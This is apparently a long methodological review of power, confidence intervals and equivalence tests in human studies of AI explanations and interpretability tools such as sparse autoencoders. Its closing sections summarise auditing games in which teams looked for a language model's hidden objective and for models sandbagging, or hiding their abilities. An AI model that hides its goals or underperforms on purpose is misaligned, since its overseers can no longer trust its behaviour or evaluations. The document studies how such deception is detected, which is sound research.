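According to the entry, 50 people per group would give sufficient power, but the field for the minimum detectable effect is blank. A comparison of two groups this size has 80% power only for effects of about d = 0.57 or more. The main idea is that explanations should matter more when developers recognise the features, which is an interaction. The same power to detect it would require the two effects to differ by about d = 0.8. Reviewers of a registered report could have asked about this before the trial started.

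### False findings without any participants

Interpretability researchers can also fool themselves before they involve any users. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 demonstration in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses falsely detected activity in the fish related to human emotions, because the researchers deliberately ran many tests without correcting for multiple comparisons.

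The paper repeats the demonstration with BERT, an older language model, after replacing everything it had learned with random values, including anything about emotions or opinions. When the model processed 300 sentences from film reviews, some of its internal activity still correlated at p < .05 with whether a review was positive or negative. Again, running many tests produces some significant correlations by chance, and correcting for the number of tests would remove most or all of them.

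Other false findings survive a correction. A simple classifier trained on the random model's activity could predict a review's sentiment better than chance. That accuracy may be real, because even a random network passes on some information about its input words, but it doesn't show that the network learned anything about sentiment. The paper cites similar results for SAEs, which can find features that look meaningful in random networks.

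*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends comparing each finding with what the same method finds in a suitable control, such as a network with random weights. This can take little effort, since 20 random controls allow a p-value as low as 1/21, just under .05. The paper also calls for measures of uncertainty, corrections for multiple tests and preregistered analyses.

Although its framework is not meant for studies of how people use explanations, the control is easy to adapt to them. Researchers could run an interpretability tool on a randomised copy of a model and give some participants that output as a placebo. If these participants audited the real model as well as people with the genuine output did, the benefit couldn't come from information about the model in the tool's output.

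### A plan for the audit study

In the first stage of a registered report, the researchers running the audit experiment could commit to the following plan. The plan requires more participants than a study of professional auditors could recruit, so it uses computer science students instead.

| Part of the plan | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Students with the tool write better audit reports than students without it |
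| Outcome | A score from 0 to 100 from a judge who doesn't know who had the tool |
| Margin | ±5 points, because the developer would not adopt the tool for a smaller gain or reject it over a smaller loss |
| Groups | 225 students with the tool, 225 without it, and 60 without it who get a strong hint about the flaw |
| Models | 15 models with different planted flaws, spread evenly across the groups, with one model per student |
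| Exclusions | Only students who fail a comprehension test or skip a practice audit, both before random assignment |
| Missing reports | A score of 0, because a student who gives up hasn't found the flaw |
| Analysis | One regression of the score on group, practice score and model, with a 90% interval for the effect of the tool |
| Stopping rule | Recruitment ends at 510 students, and nobody compares the groups before then |
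| Exploratory analyses | Time, confidence, and differences between novices and more experienced students |

Excluding people only before assignment avoids the problem in the concept-bottleneck study, where attention checks removed far more people from one condition than from another. The hint group is the sensitivity check. If a good hint adds 10 points, comparing this group with the group that has neither hint nor tool will almost certainly show it.

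The researchers choose the sample size based on the margin. Scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the researchers expect the practice score to correlate with the final score at 0.6. Adjusting for the practice score reduces the standard deviation to 20 × √(1 − 0.6²) = 16 points. The standard error is then 16 × √(2/225) ≈ 1.5 points, and the 90% interval extends about 2.5 points on either side of the estimate. If the tool has no effect, the study has 90% power to show equivalence. If the tool adds 5 points, there is a 95% chance that the whole interval will lie above zero.

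The researchers also write down what they will conclude from each possible result:

| 90% interval for the effect of the tool | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Entirely above 5 | The tool gives a worthwhile benefit |
| Above 0, but including 5 | The tool helps, perhaps by too little to be worth using |
| Entirely between −5 and 5 | Any average effect is too small to matter, provided that the hint raised scores |
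| Entirely below 0 and extending to −5 or lower | The tool makes students worse at auditing, perhaps by enough to matter |
| Including 0 and extending to 5 or −5 | The study is undecided |

If the hint doesn't raise scores, a result in the third row also counts as undecided. All the conclusions apply only to students and these 15 flaws. Because every test is one-sided, a useless tool has a 5% chance of appearing helpful and a 5% chance of appearing harmful.

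With the expected spread of scores, the interval is just under 5 points wide, too narrow to include both 0 and 5, so the last row should almost never apply. If the practice score correlates with the final score at only 0.4, the interval will be about 5.7 points wide, and power to show equivalence will fall to 79%. Before submitting the plan, the researchers can check the correlation in a pilot without the tool and recruit more students if necessary.

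## What have the larger experiments on explanations found?

A few experiments on explanations have had hundreds or thousands of participants, enough for a null result to be informative. The papers mostly report whether each difference was significant, but readers can calculate effect sizes and confidence intervals from the test statistics and group sizes. These calculations show which null results rule out a worthwhile effect and which are inconclusive.

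### One pricing model, four presentations

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments with 3,800 paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The participants estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. Everyone in an experiment saw the same apartments and the same predictions, and the main groups differed only in how the researchers presented the model.

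The model used either two features of the apartment or eight. It was also either "clear", so people could see the formula, or a "black box", so they saw only the prediction. The clear two-feature model was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The first experiment had 1,250 people, split among these four groups and a fifth with no model. After practicing on ten apartments, people in the groups with a model saw twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict (forward simulation), saw its actual prediction, and then estimated the sale price themselves. The second experiment repeated this with 750 people and prices one-tenth as high, which are closer to those in most of the US. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model. The fourth, with 800 people, tested a warning about unusual apartments.

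A comparison of two groups of about 250 people each, as in the first experiment, has a minimum detectable effect of about d = 0.25. The effects below are calculated from the reported statistics and given in standard deviations of people's average scores.

### Predicting the model

As Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues expected, people predicted the clear two-feature model best. Their errors were smaller than the average of the other three groups by 0.88 standard deviations in the first experiment (95% interval 0.73 to 1.03) and by 0.98 in the second (0.79 to 1.18). However, this comparison mixes the benefit of a simpler model with the benefit of seeing the formula. The full results make it possible to separate them:

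| Effect of seeing the formula | Two-feature model | Eight-feature model |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 0.63 better (0.45 to 0.81) | 0.18 worse (0.01 to 0.36) |
| Second experiment | 0.76 better (0.53 to 0.99) | 0.31 worse (0.09 to 0.54) |

Showing people the formula made the two-feature model easier to predict and the eight-feature model harder. The effect on the eight-feature model was not among the planned hypotheses, but it appeared in both experiments, so it is unlikely to be a fluke. People can work out two terms in their heads, but eight may only distract them. In both experiments, people who saw the eight-feature model's formula also made the largest errors in their own price estimates.

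### Following the model

On ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than the people using it, so they would have done better to copy its predictions. Having a model in any form still helped a great deal, reducing errors in people's price estimates by about 1.1 standard deviations in the first experiment.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues predicted that people would follow the clear two-feature model more closely than the black-box eight-feature one. They measured this by the gap between a person's final estimate and the model's prediction. None of the three experiments that made the comparison found a significant difference. In this table, a positive number means that people followed the clear, simple model *less* closely:

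| Experiment | Difference in the gap | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.06 | −0.09 to 0.21 |
| Second | 0.06 | −0.13 to 0.25 |
| Third | −0.09 | −0.25 to 0.08 |
| All three combined | 0.01 | −0.08 to 0.10 |

Testing this null result for equivalence requires a margin, which the researchers didn't set. They planned the first experiment to detect a difference of $50,000 with 80% power, which is about 0.25 standard deviations if their pilot study estimated the spread of scores correctly. A margin of ±0.2 standard deviations would then be about $40,000. This seems reasonable because it is 3% of the average prediction and well below the $100,000 to which the researchers rounded the predictions.

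No single experiment passes the equivalence test at ±0.2 standard deviations, though the first misses only because the upper end of its interval is 0.206. The combined result passes easily. Because this margin was chosen after the data were collected, the combined interval is more useful than the pass or fail result. It rules out a difference of more than about 0.1 standard deviations, or $20,000, in either direction. The first experiment alone is enough for the narrower question of whether the clear, simple model gets people to follow good advice more closely, since it rules out an improvement of more than 0.09 standard deviations.

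This comparison also changes the number of features, so it doesn't rule out an effect of seeing the formula on how closely people follow a model. Averaged over both models, people who saw the formula stayed further from the predictions in the first experiment, by 0.15 standard deviations (95% interval 0.03 to 0.28), but closer to them in the third, by 0.14 (0.01 to 0.28).

The third experiment also measured weight of advice, which is how far people move from their first estimate towards the model's prediction. People who saw the formula moved further, by 0.23 standard deviations (0.09 to 0.37). Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues emphasise the planned comparison, in which weight of advice didn't differ significantly. The effects of the formula are small and nobody predicted them, but they suggest that showing the formula can weaken or strengthen a model's influence, perhaps depending on whether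 people have already made their own estimate.

### Catching the model's mistakes

The formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it predicts about $1.5 million for an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People with no model gave lower estimates than people who saw this prediction. The apartment has no true price, but the prediction is clearly too high, so a larger gap between a person's estimate and the model's is better.

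People who saw the formula corrected the mistake less. In the first experiment, their estimates were about $37,000 closer to the inflated prediction (95% interval $12,000 to $61,000). The table gives the results in standard deviations, where a positive number means that the formula made people correct the model less:

| Experiment | Effect of seeing the formula | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.19 | 0.06 to 0.31 |
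| Second, with lower prices | 0.34 | 0.18 to 0.50 |
| Third, own estimate first | 0.01 | −0.13 to 0.15 |
| Fourth, no warning | 0.37 | 0.17 to 0.56 |
| Fourth, with a warning | 0.00 | −0.20 to 0.20 |

Combining the first, second and fourth experiments (the fourth without the warning) gives an effect of 0.27 (0.18 to 0.36). This is good evidence of harm and contradicts the common idea that people who can see how a model works will notice when it makes a mistake.

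Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the formula gives people too much to take in, so they miss the odd combination of rooms. To test this, the researchers warned half of the participants in the fourth experiment that the apartment was unusual. The warning helped people in general, and the researchers conclude that it also removed the harm from seeing the formula. The evidence for this apartment supports that conclusion, because the effect of the formula was significantly smaller with the warning (p ≈ .01).

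The evidence is weaker for a second invented apartment, which had the same rooms in only 350 square feet. The effect there was 0.35 without the warning and 0.16 with it. Only the first is significant, but the two don't differ significantly from each other (p ≈ .18), so the warning may have removed the harm, halved it or left it unchanged.

In the third experiment, where people made their own estimates first, the 90% interval for the harm is −0.10 to 0.13, within a margin of ±0.2. Estimating first may protect people, and it is easy to ask for. But nobody randomly assigned people to estimate first or not, and the experiments differed in other ways too. All this evidence also concerns one kind of mistake, an apartment with too many bathrooms, so even with thousands of participants it can't show whether formulas hide other kinds.

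### Adding an explanation to an AI's answer

Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, asked 300 people to make yes-or-no predictions about real individuals. Half judged whether someone had a high income, and half judged whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years. Within each task, 50 people worked alone, 50 saw an AI's prediction, and 50 saw the prediction with a short rule that explained it. Each person judged 50 cases.

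On the income task, the AI's prediction made people more accurate, but adding the explanation made no significant difference (p = .28 after correction for multiple comparisons). On the reoffending task, none of the differences was significant. Alufaisan and colleagues write that a lack of statistical power didn't cause the null result, since they had planned for more than 80% power to detect a medium effect.

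That figure applies to the design as a whole. A comparison between two groups of 50 has only 70% power to detect d = 0.5, and less after correction for multiple comparisons. The explanation group did better than the prediction-only group on the income task, and a corrected p-value of .28 implies an advantage of roughly 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, depending on how many groups the correction covered. The 95% confidence interval extends about 0.4 standard deviations on either side of that estimate, so it includes both no benefit and a large one. The conclusion in the paper's abstract, that there is no conclusive evidence of a meaningful effect, is more cautious than the one in its discussion.

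Of the 200 people who saw an AI's predictions, only 14 were more accurate than the AI they worked with. Explanations could have helped the others simply by persuading them to agree with the AI more often, but people followed the predictions about as often with explanations as without.

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) found clear benefits from explanations in two preregistered experiments with professionals. In one, 48 workers at a Siemens factory each checked 200 images of circuit boards for defects. In the other, 113 US radiologists each checked 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. Everyone saw an AI score for each image, and a random half also saw a heatmap highlighting the parts of the image that mattered most to the score.

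The main outcome was balanced accuracy, the average of two shares: faulty items caught and sound items passed.

| Outcome | Score alone | Score and heatmap | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory, balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 7.7 (3.3 to 12.0) |
| Factory, defects caught | 82.0% | 93.0% | 11.0 (3.6 to 18.4) |
| Radiology, balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% | 4.7 (1.1 to 8.3) |
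| Radiology, lesions caught | 90.4% | 90.4% | 0.0 (−4.5 to 4.4) |

The factory result is the best evidence here that an explanation can help people do their real job. Unlike the studies with three fraud analysts, the factory experiment also included enough professionals to support some conclusions about others like them. The workers were no slower with heatmaps, and 73% of those given heatmaps did better than the AI alone.

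The sample was the whole available shift, which justifies its size. Senoner and colleagues also say the experiment was well powered because the effect was large, but this is only observed power. A gain below about 4.4 points would not have been significant in a sample this small, so the true gain could well be smaller than 7.7 points.

The radiologists, by contrast, caught no more lesions with heatmaps, so their whole gain must have come from fewer false alarms. For balanced accuracy to rise by 4.7 points, the share of healthy X-rays they correctly judged healthy must have risen by about 9.4 points. That could spare many patients a needless scan, but it isn't evidence that heatmaps help doctors find disease. Only seven of the X-rays showed a lesion, so the finding that detection didn't change rests on very few cases.

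Senoner and colleagues argue that explanations help experts overrule the AI when it is wrong. The workers overruled 97% of its mistakes with heatmaps and 86% without, but the radiologists overruled fewer with heatmaps (51%) than without (58%). The AI's reported accuracy implies that it made only five mistakes in each experiment, two missed faults and three false alarms, so either result could easily change with five other images.

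Heatmaps may have helped in the factory, when the other explanations did so little, because they show people where to look. People can then see for themselves whether a part is missing, whereas a rule about someone's age and criminal record gives them nothing to check. This seems more likely than the reason Senoner and colleagues emphasise, which is that experts can compare an explanation with what they know. When they repeated the factory task with untrained people online, heatmaps still raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points. But no experiment here compared the two kinds of explanation on the same task, so the reason suggested here remains a guess.

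### What the averages leave open

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into a weighted average. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) narrowed 393 articles to nine that reported enough detail and measured accuracy in separate groups. Eleven comparisons from these articles, with 999 observations, tested AI advice with explanations against AI advice alone.

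On average, explanations raised performance by 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95% interval of −0.15 to 0.30, which Schemmer and colleagues summarise as no effect. The 90% interval is about −0.12 to 0.26, so the result would fail an equivalence test at ±0.2. The result rules out a medium average benefit but not a small one that might be worth having. Some of the explanations only showed how certain the AI was, which makes the average harder to interpret.

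The variation between studies matters more than the average. The confidence interval describes only the average effect, and it would keep narrowing as researchers added studies, even if explanations helped in half of them and did harm in the other half. Schemmer and colleagues' prediction interval for the effect in a new setting runs from −0.59, where explanations do considerable harm, to 0.74, where they are very useful.

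If true effects follow a bell curve around 0.07 with the estimated standard deviation of 0.26, explanations would help by more than 0.2 in about 31% of settings and hurt by more than 0.2 in about 15%. These shares are uncertain because 11 comparisons are too few to measure the variation well. Even a precisely estimated average of zero wouldn't show that a particular explanation is useless.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a much larger, preregistered meta-analysis of 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People working with an AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (95% interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations (0.07 to 0.39).

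To see whether explanations mattered, they compared the 142 effect sizes from conditions with explanations with the 228 from conditions without:

| Comparison | With explanations | Without explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, against person alone | 0.62 (0.51 to 0.73) | 0.65 (0.52 to 0.78) |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.25 (−0.43 to −0.06) | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) |

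Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that explanations didn't significantly affect performance, and suggest that researchers might give explanations less attention. The paper doesn't report intervals for the differences, but they can be roughly estimated by treating the two columns as independent. In the first row, the difference is −0.03, with a 90% interval of −0.17 to 0.11, so it passes an equivalence test at ±0.2. In the second row, the difference is −0.04, with a 90% interval of −0.27 to 0.19, so it fails.

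These figures are weaker evidence than their precision suggests. Experiments weren't randomly assigned to include explanations, and researchers may add them mainly when the task is difficult or the AI is poor. The true effect of working with an AI also varies widely between experiments (a standard deviation of about 0.63 in the comparison with people alone), which makes it hard to detect what explanations contribute. This standard deviation doesn't measure how much the effect of explanations itself varies. The 11 direct comparisons, though few, are better suited to estimating both the effect of explanations and how much it varies.

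*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), the most recent meta-analysis, covers 27 articles. Based on data from 7,706 participants, it reports that explanations add a small gain over AI advice alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so this small gain may be partly an artefact. The type of explanation had no significant effect on the results, though comparing different studies is a poor way to find out which type works best.

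### A direct comparison of explanation types

In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) compared three types of explanation in one experiment. They randomly assigned 236 people to four groups of about 59 and asked them to estimate Dutch house prices with the help of an AI. One group got no explanation, and another got scores for the importance of each feature. A third saw a point counterfactual, a slightly different house for which the AI would have predicted a lower price. The last saw an interval counterfactual, which gives a range of values for each feature rather than a single value.

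In the first part of the experiment, people saw the AI's prediction, with or without an explanation, and estimated the true price. The reported coefficients and p-values imply these reductions in error compared with no explanation, in standard deviations of single estimates:

| Explanation | Reduction in error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | 0.10 | −0.04 to 0.23 |
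| Point counterfactual | 0.12 | −0.01 to 0.26 |
| Interval counterfactual | 0.16 | 0.03 to 0.30 |

Only the last interval excludes zero. The advantage of interval explanations over point counterfactuals is 0.04, with an interval of roughly −0.10 to 0.18, and Röber and colleagues report no significant differences between the explanation types. Contrary to the abstract, the results therefore do not clearly show that interval explanations are superior to the other types. All three may help slightly, but the data are insufficient to tell which helps most.

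In the second part, people estimated what the AI would predict for new houses, and the groups didn't differ significantly. With 59 people per group, the minimum detectable effect is about d = 0.5, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit for forward simulation. Röber and colleagues interpret the better price estimates in the first part as a sign that people understood the model better. But people could make better estimates just by staying closer to the AI's prediction, so the second part is the better test of understanding.

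In the third part, people chose for each house whether to rely on the AI or on themselves. Those who had seen interval counterfactuals chose the AI significantly more often than the group without explanations. This was probably a good choice, since people tended to make larger errors on their own. When the researchers hid three of the ten features, no group differed significantly from the one without explanations.

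### Sorting the findings

In the table, a finding counts as a help or a harm if its 95% interval excludes zero, and as no worthwhile difference if its 90% interval lies within ±0.2 standard deviations. A stricter margin would make some of the null results inconclusive. The sentiment experiments that Guo and colleagues reanalysed probably count as no worthwhile difference, since no explanation seemed to add more than 2 points of accuracy.

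| Verdict | Finding | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Helps | Seeing a two-feature formula makes the model easier to predict | Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues |
| Helps | Heatmaps help factory workers catch defects | Senoner and colleagues |
| Helps | Heatmaps improve radiologists' balanced accuracy, through fewer false alarms | Senoner and colleagues |
| Helps | Interval counterfactuals slightly improve price estimates, compared with no explanation | Röber and colleagues |
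| No worthwhile difference | People follow a clear two-feature model about as closely as a black-box eight-feature one | Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues |
| No worthwhile difference | Seeing the formula doesn't stop people correcting a mistake if they have already made their own estimate | Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues |
| Harms | Seeing the formula makes people correct a mistake less if they have had no warning and made no estimate of their own | Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues |
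| Harms | Seeing an eight-feature formula makes the model harder to predict | Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues |
| Undetermined | Whether rules that explain an AI's predictions about income or reoffending improve decisions | Alufaisan and colleagues |
| Undetermined | Whether heatmaps help radiologists find more lesions | Senoner and colleagues |
| Undetermined | Which type of explanation works best, and whether any of the three helps people predict the AI | Röber and colleagues |
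| Undetermined | Whether an explanation will help or harm in a new setting | Schemmer and colleagues |

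## What do human studies of language-model interpretability tools show?

The large experiments on explanations mostly used models with a few inputs, such as the size of an apartment. A language model's output depends on billions of learned numbers, so researchers have built tools that show people parts of its internal activity. Human studies of these tools are much smaller than the earlier experiments. Many test only whether people find a tool's output meaningful, which is easier than testing whether it helps them do a task.

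### Features and how people judge them

As a language model processes a piece of text, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every word, called activations. A single number in the list rarely has a clear meaning, because it responds to many unrelated things. An SAE rewrites the whole list as a sum of a few pieces from a much larger set:

activations ≈ constant + f₁ × d₁ + f₂ × d₂ + …

Each d is a fixed direction that the SAE learns in training, and each f is how strongly that feature is active on the current word. Training favours accurate reconstructions and penalises the use of many features at once, so almost all f values are zero. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) trained an SAE on a model that sorts news articles by topic. The SAE turned each list of 768 numbers into 6,144 features, of which only eight could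 be active at a time. One of the 6,144 features responded to sports statistics.

This training does not require a feature to make sense to people. To find out whether it does, researchers show someone the texts on which the feature is most active and ask what the texts have in common. People can check only a tiny sample of features this way. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features in total, and noted that researchers had not agreed on how to measure an SAE's quality.

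### A blinded comparison of two kinds of SAE

The penalty in a standard SAE also makes it underestimate how active its features are. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, reduced this problem by deciding which features are active separately from estimating how strongly they activate. With half as many active features, their Gated SAEs reconstruct activations about as well as standard ones. They ran a blinded rating study to check whether the features had become harder to understand.

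Five raters judged features from the language model Pythia-2.8B. Each rated one feature from a standard SAE and one from a Gated SAE at 15 places in the model (three sites in each of five layers), for 150 features in total. Seven raters did the same at 12 places in Gemma-7B, except that one of them rated twice as many features as the others, for 192 in total. The features came in random order, and raters didn't know which kind of SAE had produced them. They were also meant not to know the site or layer, but a technical problem revealed the site for some Gemma features. For each feature, the rater looked for an explanation of when it was active, then answered whether it was interpretable with "No" (scored 0), "Maybe" (1) or "Yes" (2).

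Rajamanoharan and colleagues then compared 171 pairs of features, matched by rater, model, layer and site. Gated features scored 0.13 higher on average (90% interval 0 to 0.26), equivalent to 13 in every 100 features moving up one step, such as from "Maybe" to "Yes". A one-sided test of whether Gated features are more interpretable gave p = .060. The intervals were −0.07 to 0.33 for Pythia alone and −0.04 to 0.29 for Gemma alone. Rajamanoharan and colleagues conclude that they can't definitively call the Gated features more interpretable, but that the features are "at least comparable".

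The paper sets no margin, so the margins in this table are only illustrations:

| Claim about Gated features | What the 90% interval must do | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| More interpretable | Lie entirely above 0 | Narrowly fails |
| Not worse by 0.1 or more | Lie entirely above −0.1 | Passes |
| Equivalent within ±0.2 | Lie between −0.2 and 0.2 | Fails, because it reaches 0.26 |
| Equivalent within ±0.3 | Lie between −0.3 and 0.3 | Passes |

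"At least comparable" is therefore a fair description, because it claims non-inferiority, which is what matters most for a method that already has another advantage. The abstract's phrase "similarly interpretable" also implies that Gated features aren't much better, and the data support that only with a generous margin. With a margin of ±0.3, a one-step change in 30 out of 100 features would count as negligible.

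How large would the study have to be to settle whether Gated features are better? The 90% interval extends 0.13 either side of the estimate, so the standard error is about 0.13 / 1.645 = 0.079. With 171 pairs, the differences within pairs must then have a standard deviation of about 0.079 × √171 = 1.03. For a one-sided test with 80% power,

pairs = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 1.03² / 0.13² ≈ 390

and a two-sided test would need about 500.

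This calculation assumes that the true difference is 0.13, as the study observed. If the true difference is half as large, the required number of pairs rises to about 1,560. If it is 0.2, about 165 pairs are enough. The original study therefore had a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.2, but only about a 50% chance of detecting one of 0.13.

The calculation also assumes that new pairs would vary as much as the old ones and that all pairs are independent. Independence is doubtful because each rater typically judged 12 or 15 pairs. Pairing removes the effect of how leniently a rater scores overall, but one rater may respond more than another to whatever distinguishes the two kinds of feature. If the differences recorded by one rater correlate at just 0.05, the 90% interval widens to about −0.04 to 0.30. Gated features would still meet the criterion of being no more than 0.1 worse, but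 equivalence within ±0.3 would be borderline. A new study would then need roughly 660 pairs, or about 44 raters judging 15 pairs each.

### Similar ratings without an equivalence test

The JumpReLU SAE, a later design, sets a feature to zero when its activity is below a learned threshold. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) compared it with Gated SAEs and with TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the most active features. They chose 81 SAEs, 27 of each kind, from three layers of a newer Gemma model. Five raters each judged one feature from every SAE, again without knowing where it came from. This produced 405 ratings, 135 for each kind.

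The three kinds of SAE received similar shares of "Yes", "Maybe" and "No". The paper concludes from this that their features are similarly interpretable, and its abstract states that the better reconstructions do "not come at the cost of interpretability". That is a claim of non-inferiority, but the paper reports no non-inferiority or equivalence test. It gives a separate 95% interval for each share. These intervals show how precisely the study measured each kind of SAE, but they don't directly show how large a difference between two kinds could be.

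The study might well have passed such a test. The same five raters judged all three kinds of SAE at the same places and at similar levels of sparsity, so the ratings for any two kinds form 135 pairs. If the differences within pairs varied as much as in the Gated study, the 90% interval would extend about 0.15 either side of the estimate. The study would then show equivalence within ±0.2 if the average difference were no more than about 0.05.

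However, the result would depend heavily on whether differences from the same rater are correlated. Each rater contributed 27 pairs to a comparison, so a correlation of 0.05 would widen the interval to about ±0.22. No result could then pass an equivalence test with a margin of ±0.2.

Even a precise result would not settle how well such ratings track the qualities that make an SAE useful, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe as unclear. A person can find a convincing theme in the texts that activate a feature and still be unable to predict which new texts will activate it.

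### Replacing ratings with tests

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, measured understanding with a task that has a right answer. A person sees five short texts, four of which activate a feature, and tries to pick out the intruder, which doesn't. If the feature has a recognisable meaning, the intruder should stand out, even if the person can't put the meaning into words.

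Across 56 features from a small language model, people picked the intruder 65% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Judging from these shares, the standard deviation between features was probably about 30 points. If so, the 95% confidence interval for the average is roughly 57% to 73%, far above chance.

That interval covers uncertainty about other features of the same kind, but not about other people, because Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves. They knew the method well and had practised reading features, so newcomers might score lower. On a smaller set of 40 features, two people's scores correlated at 0.87, with a 95% interval of about 0.77 to 0.93. This agreement is encouraging, but two people are too few to show how much scores vary from person to person.

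Scores for single features are also much less certain than the average. A person typically saw 10 to 20 sets of texts per feature. With 10 sets and a true accuracy of 65%, the observed score would often be off by 15 points, so some of the apparent differences between features are noise.

The intruder task would be a better outcome measure than ratings for comparing two kinds of SAE, but it would need a large sample of features. With a standard deviation of 30 points, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 565 features from each kind of SAE. Pairing features by layer and site would reduce that number if features from the same layer and site tend to get similar scores.

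Other researchers test the feature descriptions that people read. Language models usually write these in ordinary English, and the results can be long and vague. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) proposed a short formal notation instead. For a feature that responds to times such as "4 p.m.", the notation specifies a time followed by the exact string "p.m.".

In one study, researchers gave 24 AI experts from their own institution descriptions of 12 features in GPT-2, an old language model. For each feature, the experts wrote three phrases they thought would activate it and one similar phrase they thought wouldn't. The score was the difference between the strongest activation from the first three phrases and the activation from the fourth. This is a strict test of understanding because it requires people to know which similar phrases don't activate the feature.

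On average, people did as well or better with the formal notation for 9 of the 12 features. Boggust and colleagues take this as evidence that the notation helps people build accurate mental models, but the evidence is weak. If neither kind of description were better, and ties were impossible, the notation would still win on at least 9 of 12 features about 7% of the time. The 95% interval for the share of features on which the notation does at least as well runs from 43% to 95%. They also chose only features for which both descriptions were accurate.

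Boggust and colleagues used non-inferiority tests with a 5% margin elsewhere in the paper, but on scores from a language model instead of human results. The human data would have suited such a test too. The text doesn't give an average difference between the two kinds of description or an interval for it. Boggust and colleagues acknowledge that larger user studies could measure the benefit properly.

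### Reading a model's own reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people often treat this text as an account of how the model reached its answer. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which earlier sentences in the text influenced a later one. To find the true answer, they deleted one earlier sentence at a time and let the model continue. If the meaning of the later sentence changed, the deleted one had influenced it.

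In a preregistered study, 80 people with university degrees answered the same 50 questions about solutions to simple maths problems. Each question marked a sentence and gave four options, exactly one of which had influenced it. People also saw what the sentence would have become without that option. They chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

If all 4,000 answers were independent, the 95% interval would be about 27.6% to 30.4%, so people would be slightly but clearly better than chance. That interval is too narrow for a claim about reasoning texts in general, because everyone answered the same 50 questions. If accuracy varied between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points, the interval for similar questions would be roughly 23% to 35%, and it would be unclear whether people beat chance.

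Both intervals rule out the accuracy someone would need to follow a model's reasoning reliably, so they support the same practical conclusion and make this null result much more informative than most. However, the result applies only to the narrow skill of telling which sentence caused another. A reader who can't do this may still notice when the text openly describes a plan to deceive the user.

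### Four teams and a hidden objective

None of these studies tests whether a tool helps people find a problem they didn't already know about. Barez and colleagues note that it is unclear whether current interpretability methods can deal with failures that behavioural tests miss. The most direct human evidence on this question comes from an auditing game by Marks and colleagues, in which every team found the hidden objective except the one that could only query the model.

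This result favours access to the model's internals and training data as strongly as it could have, but with only four teams the p-value is .25. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, each team would be equally likely to be the one that failed, so the probability that it was the team without access is 1/4. The result also doesn't show which kind of access mattered, because the team that failed had neither.

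The game provides even less information about SAEs. Among the teams with the same access, both teams with SAEs succeeded, and so did the one without. Two successes in two attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 16% to 100%. The times don't help either, because the two SAE teams took 1.5 and 31 hours. With times that far apart, a conventional 95% interval for the ratio of typical times with and without SAEs extends more than a trillionfold in each direction.

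The table shows the smallest p-value that a comparison could produce if every team with a tool succeeded and every team without it failed:

| Teams with the tool | Teams without it | Smallest possible p-value (two-sided) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | .25 |
| 2 | 2 | .33 |
| 3 | 3 | .10 |
| 4 | 4 | .03 |

Even if a tool turned certain failure into certain success, a study would need about eight teams to produce a significant result. For a realistic tool that raised the success rate from 50% to 90%, the study would need about 17 teams per arm to reach 80% power by the usual formula, and a few more with an exact test, which is safer for such small samples.

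The game is still valuable because one success is enough to show that people can find a concealed objective. But it can't show how much SAEs add or how often other teams would succeed.

A later game, reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), had a less encouraging outcome. A single team tried to identify which of five models were hiding their abilities. It classified only one model correctly, and two after it was allowed to train them. Taylor and colleagues say that results from one team can't support statistical guarantees. Like the success in the first game, this failure shows that such an outcome is possible but doesn't establish how often it would occur.

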